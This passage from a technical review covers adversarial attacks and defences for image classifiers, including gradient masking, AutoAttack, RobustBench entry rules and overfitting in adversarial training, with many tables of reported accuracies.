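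For a few networks, the lower bound on robust accuracy from certification is close to the upper bound from attacks. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network that classified 32.64% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and its developers proved robustness on 32.24%, so the true figure lies between the two. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues note that for most networks, provable bounds fall well below the true figure. Researchers therefore rely on the upper bound, which is looser when the attack is weaker.

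### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss, and under gradient masking it doesn't have one. Athalye and colleagues found three ways a defence's design can cause masking, and a way to get around each.

| Problem | Cause | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or numerical instability | Run the network normally, but use a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient |
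| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long loop of computation that processes the image before classification | Rewrite the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the loop |

Attackers can get around shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so the slope of the rounding is zero there and PGD gets no useful gradient. But rounding changes the image only slightly, so the attacker can treat the slope as 1. The attacker computes the network's gradient at the rounded image and uses it to change the original. If this raises a value from 100 to 105, the rounded value goes from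 96 to 112, so the network's input changes by 16.

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference, whose developers had all claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks cut four of these to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the last to 55%. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' PGD method kept 47% accuracy, consistent with their original claims.

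The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each sign indicates that a gradient attack is performing worse than it should, but the absence of these signs is weaker evidence that the attack is working properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

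### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known tools to break all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks. Often the original testers had reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

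Some of the weaknesses were almost trivial. One defence ended by computing $\log(\exp(y))$, which equals $y$ but makes the gradients numerically unstable, and removing that step was enough to break the defence. Another tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and checking whether the scores changed unusually. Its developers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the noise and altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

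k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are the largest, so the loss is a series of small plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient describes only the plateau that the image is on. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps, and took 100 steps in this way. An adversarially trained network with k-Winners-Take-All, for which the developers had claimed 50.0% robust accuracy, kept 0.16%. PGD training alone does far better than that, so the addition had made the network worse.

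Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. But attacks designed by hand are hard to compare across papers and can contain mistakes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes code that let changes reach 160/255 when the limit was 8/255. Once the attack kept to the limit, the defence retained some robustness. Accuracy under an attack that exceeds the limit is not a valid upper bound on accuracy within it.

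### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack aims to give most of the benefit of hand-tuning an attack without the tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images still classified correctly after the previous ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

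The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size so that it explores the allowed region early and refines its result later. It starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole region, and checks its progress at set points during 100 iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. It does the same if the highest loss has not risen since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.

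One version maximises cross-entropy. This can fail on a very confident network, as the gradient shows. Write $z_i$ for the network's score for label $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability computed from it. Then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\bigl(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\bigr)$$

When $p_y$ is almost 1, the other probabilities are almost 0, and so is the gradient. Suppose three labels have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. Its probability is 0.87, and the gradient is usable. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the combined probability of the wrong labels shrinks to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

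The other version of Auto-PGD uses a margin-based loss, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the scores before conversion to probabilities). For a correctly classified image it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the second and third highest scores. In the example it equals $-2/4$, or $-0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ after the multiplication by 100. It rises to zero as the runner-up catches up with the correct label. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.

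The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Croce and Hein tested attacks on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, the best ordinary PGD they tried left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the margin-based loss lowered the average to 48.53%, even without targeting particular labels.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer and then checks whether that change fits the budget. It follows the gradients of the scores and does not use cross-entropy. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't affect it. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after submitting 5,000 altered images to the network.

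The results for six CIFAR-10 defences show why AutoAttack needs all of its component attacks. Each figure is the robust accuracy after the attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
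| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Hidden-space restriction | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the network with neural level sets, the cross-entropy gradients had almost vanished, and the margin-based attack exposed a weakness that the cross-entropy attack missed. FAB was the strongest of the four attacks against bilateral adversarial training, but accuracy under all four attacks combined is almost two points lower than under FAB alone, because different attacks fool the network on different images. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack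 lowered it the most.

Square Attack was also the strongest attack on MNIST, reducing the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for either version of Auto-PGD. A likely reason is that the network's first layer applies a threshold to pixels, so the gradient is zero for any pixel well below it and gives a gradient attack no direction for changing that pixel.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that had no random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the result from an attack with 180 restarts, which needs much more computation.

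### Rules for entering the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under these attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues admit only networks that meet three conditions, so that AutoAttack's figures stay reliable.

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general, which excludes defences that round the input.
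- The network must give the same output every time it receives the same image. If the answer varies at random, even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules exclude some defences that might work. Croce and colleagues accept that bias because they know of no standard test that is reliable for the excluded types, and say they will relax the rules if one appears. Developers must also publish a paper on their method and share the network's weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

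AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached, because a black-box attack should add little if the gradients are sound. The maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

### What stronger attacks did to the rankings

For most entries, the two columns differ by less than a point. The selection below shows CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 or 0.031 as of 2 April 2026, including those with the largest differences.

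| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Defence based on the same network, with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
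| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Hidden-space restriction | 89.16% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse is added to a network that has already been adversarially trained. It replaces small deviations of an internal signal from its average with the average itself, on the theory that attacks depend on such deviations more than correct classification does. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the top network's accuracy by 1.57 percentage points, to 75.28%. But removing small deviations also flattens the slope that gradient-based attacks follow, much as rounding does. When testers got around this by combining Auto-PGD with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, and the network without MeanSparse returned to first place.

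The neural ODE defence, which adds a block based on differential equations, lost more robust accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked it with adversarial examples made for the ordinary network it builds on. In all three cases, the defended network ended up with lower robust accuracy than the plain one. Testers attacked the additions harder than they attacked the plain networks, so a difference as small as 0.61 points doesn't show that MeanSparse does harm, but the apparent gain has gone.

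k-Winners-Take-All fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one. This was a different network from the one that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%.

PGD training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD in 2017, and stronger attacks have since lowered the figure for their released CIFAR-10 network only to 44.04%. Better attacks may still exist. A literature review by Talluri (2026), *AUTO-ART*, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

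### Masking by accident in TRADES

Adversarial training can also mask gradients unintentionally. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 networks with TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, the first network's accuracy was 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while the second's was 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack accounted for most of the second network's drop.

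They then trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted a network as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square Attack. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the TRADES penalty, and the batch size is the number of images per weight update. At a learning rate of 0.1, the counts were as follows:

| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
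|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With $\beta = 3$ and a batch size of 128, training with a learning rate of 0.01 produced no masked networks.

Li and colleagues blame the attack that TRADES uses in training, which searches for a large difference between two sets of outputs without using the correct label. The network can reduce the penalty by making that difference hard to find with gradient steps. In some passes through the data, a masked network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should never happen when the attack works.

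To detect this during training, they use linear extrapolation to calculate how much further the loss would rise if the attack moved from its final image to the best point in the allowed region. The value is near zero when PGD has converged and large when it has stalled. When the value passes a threshold, they add random noise to the training images to try to return the network to a state in which PGD works, though some networks recovered without it.

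### Watching the attack step by step

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) argues against reading robustness directly from measures like this one, which describe the path of an attack. The paper compares small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained one network on PGD examples with a budget of 0.1 and another with a budget of 0.2, mixing in clean images both times, then recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps. The two loss curves were nearly the same, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, but under attack at a budget of 0.2, one network scored 8.35% and the other 68.24%.

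The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar curves would be expected. The results on gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was slightly more robust at the smaller budget and far more robust at the larger one, so steady gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness. Durgule did not run AutoAttack and tested only one small architecture.

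## How robustness is lost during training

The loss can fall during adversarial training without the network becoming more robust, because the attack changes along with the network. Training on single-step attacks is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD collapses within a few hundred weight updates. Multi-step training mostly avoids that collapse but suffers from robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising.

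### The collapse under FGSM training

Label leaking, an early sign of problems with FGSM training, occurs when a network trained on FGSM examples classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This happened with the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image can reveal that label.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* follows the collapse almost batch by batch, using an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. In three runs it came between epochs 19 and 21, an epoch being one pass through the training images. In one of these epochs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. More frequent checkpoints show several overlapping changes:

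1. The FGSM direction separates from the PGD direction. Their cosine similarity falls from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before accuracy under PGD drops.
2. The least secure images become vulnerable. About 16% of the images that were robust at first fail at least 100 batches before the median one, and they tend to be those whose correct label led by the smallest margin.
3. Most of the rest follow within about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD falls from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rises from 73% to 80%.
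4. The network ends up with masked gradients. Accuracy under three-step PGD rises to 86%, although ten-step PGD fools the network on almost every image.

By then the FGSM examples are harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

The training loss does almost nothing to reverse the collapse in robustness. In the same experiment, a running average of the weights was still robust after the collapse. At points tested along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness.

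In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM at budgets other than the 8/255 used in training. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network withstands changes of about the size it trained on, but misclassifies images at some smaller sizes. FGSM skips those sizes in its single step, while PGD's smaller steps reach them. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting.

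Other work describes the same failure in terms of what the network recognises. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the failure as overfitting to a trigger, like the planted pattern that makes a tampered network give a chosen answer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it used for more than one class (wheels, for example, could help identify both cars and trucks). This finding comes from comparing checkpoints before and after the collapse, so it can't show whether losing the features caused the collapse or resulted from it.

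### Random starts

"Free" adversarial training also takes single steps, but it doesn't usually collapse. *Fast is better than free* (2020) proposed that this is because the free method starts each attack from the previous change to the images, whereas plain FGSM starts from zero. The paper's method, often called FGSM-RS, is in effect PGD with a single step. It starts from a random change, takes one FGSM step, and clips the result to the budget.

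The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. All runs used the same general speed-ups, including half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from zero, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
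| FGSM from the previous batch's change | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", 8 repeats of each batch | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The failure at 16/255 is consistent with epsilon overfitting. A step of twice the budget moves a colour value to the edge of the allowed range wherever it started, so after clipping nearly every value has changed by exactly 8/255, as it does when FGSM starts from zero. By contrast, an upward step of 8/255 moves a value that starts at +3/255 to the edge, but moves one that starts at -3/255 only to +5/255, so the network trains on changes of many sizes.

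The paper describes random-start FGSM as equal in effectiveness to PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD. With the same speed-ups, though, PGD was 4.6 percentage points more robust than FGSM and took more than five times as long to train.

### Keeping the loss close to linear

FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is nearly linear across the allowed region. In 2020 Andriushchenko and Flammarion connected the collapse to a loss of this local linearity and proposed a penalty, GradAlign, to preserve it. For a random change $\eta$ within the budget, the penalty is

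$$1 - \cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\bigr)$$

The penalty is 0 when the gradients at the original image and at the nearby point have the same direction, and 1 when they are perpendicular. The training loss includes a multiple of this penalty. This is slow because reducing the penalty requires differentiating an expression that already contains gradients.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no penalty. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget, takes an FGSM step, and does not clip the result to the budget. This gives more varied perturbations with almost no extra computation.

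To compare such methods fairly, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty of them with the same networks, the same 100-epoch schedule and no extra data. They kept the checkpoint with the highest ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images and averaged the results over three runs. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Seconds |
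|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| "Free" | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

GradAlign was barely more robust than N-FGSM and took almost three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it took longer than PGD training and was less robust than N-FGSM (17.87% against 18.79%). LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a percentage point of the best PGD result on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was about as robust as PGD (19.88% against 19.77%). On these benchmarks, single-step training is now nearly as robust as PGD training, provided that it doesn't collapse.

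Random starts alone don't make robustness consistent between runs. The standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.33 points for random-start FGSM, compared with 0.15 for PGD with weight averaging. For ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, it was 25.27 points, around a mean of 32.46%. At least one ELLE run had evidently failed, yet accuracy under ten-step PGD varied by only 3.46 points, so a routine PGD check during training can miss a collapse.

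### Adapting the attack to the network

SORA is a single-step method that chooses its step size from the curvature of the loss. Suppose the slope of the loss along the FGSM direction has halved by the end of a step. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach zero after a second step of the same length, and the loss will be at its peak there. Going further would make the attack weaker. The rule that Teymourian and colleagues derive from this is

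$$\alpha^* = \min\Bigl(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Bigr)$$

where $v$ is a running average of the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. They set $\alpha_0$ to 0.02 and the maximum to twice the budget, or 16/255. When the slope halves, $v$ is 0.5 and the step is 0.04, about 10/255. Once $v$ exceeds about 0.68, the rule gives the maximum.

For each batch, SORA does the following.

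1. Add random noise within the budget, and compute the gradient there.
2. Draw a separate step size for every colour value, anywhere from 0 to $\alpha^*$, and move the value by that amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the result to the valid colour range, but not to the budget.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images. The backward pass that gives the weight gradient also gives the slope at the end of the step.
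5. Update the weights, $v$ and the value of $\alpha^*$ for the next batch.

The curvature estimate adds almost no computation, but it is always one batch out of date. Teymourian and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because one update changes the weights only slightly. The gradients also show early signs of collapse. In an FGSM run, the similarity between the gradients at the two ends of the step began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

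The tests of SORA used PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples, and ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes. The perturbation budget was 8/255. AAER, another single-step method, penalises cases where the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
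| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The large difference on PathMNIST depends partly on the rules of the comparison. Each method used one configuration for all datasets. The older methods' configurations came from earlier work, and a configuration tuned on CIFAR-10 may not suit tissue images. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but report that they either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found some that greatly reduced accuracy on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

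SORA's advantage on PathMNIST comes mainly from its adaptive step size. Removing it cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes cut it only to 45.35%. The variety of step sizes, which the theory of epsilon overfitting emphasises, therefore mattered little once the maximum step was right. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive rule chose the maximum step almost throughout training, so adapting the step size can't have contributed much there.

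Another approach adapts the budget to each image. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct label, then doubled the budget for one group to 16/255. Training stayed stable when this was the most confident group, but was much more likely to collapse when it was the least confident group, which consists mostly of images the network already gets wrong. With 32 groups, halving the budget for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and PGD accuracy by 0.47 points.

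One single-step method gives each image a perturbation budget between 4/255 and 12/255 according to its confidence rank, and adjusts the target labels of misclassified images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD was 59.33%, four points above the next-best single-step method in the same comparison. An attack on the gap between label scores reduced its accuracy to 49.86%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 48.08%, below the 48.94% of an earlier method, FGSM-PGK. Most of its apparent lead therefore comes from making cross-entropy a less effective loss for PGD to maximize.

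A collapse can also be undone after it starts. The method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and, if it has dropped more than 8 points below its best, replaces the weights with their running average. The result is sensitive to when this reset happens. In one run, the 8-point threshold led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a 10-point threshold, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

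The reset also needs a training loss that keeps the average robust for long enough. It doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually collapses along with the weights. With a more suitable loss, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of the four runs with it did, but four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

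Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting in 2020. A common training schedule keeps the learning rate high for 100 epochs and then cuts it sharply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD, robust test accuracy jumps just after the cut and then falls over the following epochs. The smaller updates first let the network reach a better solution, then let it fit details of individual training images that don't carry over to new ones.

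The loss of robustness can be large. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the accuracy of a ten-step method called MART under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 15.53% at its best epoch to 9.26% at its last. Its clean accuracy fell much less, from 38.41% to 36.83%, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed most of the loss.

Early stopping avoids the decline. The trainer sets aside some training images, attacks them with PGD after each epoch, and keeps the weights that were most accurate on the attacked images. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods they examined. Papers had often compared a new method with the final, overfitted weights of the old one.

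The choice of checkpoint also affects newer comparisons. BETA, a training method by Robey, Latorre and colleagues, uses the attack described in Cevher's slides, which targets each wrong label in turn, and it doesn't overfit robustly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA is far more robust than the baselines at the last checkpoint but only comparable at the best one. Its benefit is mainly that it removes the need to choose when to stop training.

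A faster optimiser doesn't prevent overfitting either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that by epochs 10 to 15, models trained with Muon, a recent rule for updating weights, had reached 40% to 44% accuracy against several types of attack combined, compared with 25% to 35% for standard gradient descent. Several Muon runs still overfitted later, and the paper recommends early stopping on robust validation accuracy.

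### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and moves it slightly towards the current weights after every update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The averaged copy is used for classification. Pan and Yao set $\tau$ to 0.9995, so the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Fluctuations between updates largely cancel out.

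In their benchmark, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100, and added about 1% to the CIFAR-10 training time. Clean accuracy fell by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. The gain in AutoAttack accuracy is larger than the difference between most of the fast methods, so a comparison in which only one side uses averaging is weak evidence about the training attack.

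### Why robust test accuracy falls

One explanation is a shortage of data. A network has to correctly classify a whole region around each image, which takes more examples to learn than classifying the images alone. Adding data helps adversarial training more than ordinary training, and synthetic images are now a common source of extra data.

However, removing the right images can also help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hardest 10,000 began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 didn't change. They then left out one group or the other:

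| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hard images improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Removing more than about 20% of the training set made robustness decline again, so these images still have some value. The best cutoff depends on the perturbation budget.

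A linear classifier shows why attacks make hard images harder. An image influences the weights roughly in proportion to the probability the classifier gives the wrong label. If an attack lowers the score by 1, that probability rises from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy image with a score of 5, and from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard image with a score of 0.5. The attack therefore shifts much of the training effort to images near the decision boundary.

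Lee and colleagues argue that the network can fit these images only by memorising them. Networks whose training data included the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, but a network that had never seen them scored 0%. Part of that gap arises because the images were chosen from those that networks tend to get wrong. A stronger test used networks trained on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training gave 77.60% clean test accuracy, about the same as with the 10,000 easiest, but PGD training gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

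Wrong labels don't seem to be the main cause of this pattern, though they could produce it. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust test accuracy followed nearly the same curve as before. Giving random labels to 5,000 easy images lowered robust test accuracy throughout training. The correct labels on the hard images evidently contributed little to robustness.

Which images are too hard also depends on the network. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs (six training methods with ten random seeds each). They then looked for images that all 60 networks of a design misclassified under attack, testing each network at its most robust epoch. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much wider network. Bad labels therefore aren't the whole problem, since a larger network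 can learn most of those images robustly.

They then built training sets in which up to 20% of the images that ResNet-18 could learn were replaced by ones it couldn't. Robust overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images. This is more direct evidence than the timing of the training curves, because the experiment changes the suspected cause while keeping the training method the same.

Lee and Chung also varied the targets using distillation, in which a network learns to match the probabilities of another network, its teacher. When the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points from the best epoch to the last across five distillation methods. With an uncertain teacher, it fell by 0.53 points, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.59% instead of 40.68%. The teachers also differed in other ways, but across a larger collection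 of teachers, uncertainty on these images predicted the student's robustness well. The teacher's own robustness was negatively correlated with the student's.

A further explanation concerns sharp minima, which are solutions where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Such solutions are thought to carry over poorly to new images. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to avoid them by attacking the weights as well as the images:

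$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights, limited in each layer to a small fraction of that layer's overall size. Each update works as follows.

1. Attack the batch with PGD as usual.
2. Compute the weight gradient on the attacked images, and move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
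3. Compute the weight gradient again at the displaced weights.
4. Restore the original weights, and use the gradient from step 3 to take an ordinary step that lowers the loss.

Weight perturbation adds one forward-backward pass to an update that already has several. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) describes it as effective against robust overfitting, and the results of Zhao and colleagues are consistent with that. On Tiny-ImageNet, MART lost 6.27 points by the last epoch, while a ten-step method with weight perturbation had the same AutoAttack accuracy, 18.21%, at its best and last checkpoints. The two methods also choose their attacks differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. A flat training loss is not enough by itself to preserve robustness, because the loss under FGSM training was nearly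 flat all the way from the robust weights to the collapsed ones.

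## What more data and larger networks add

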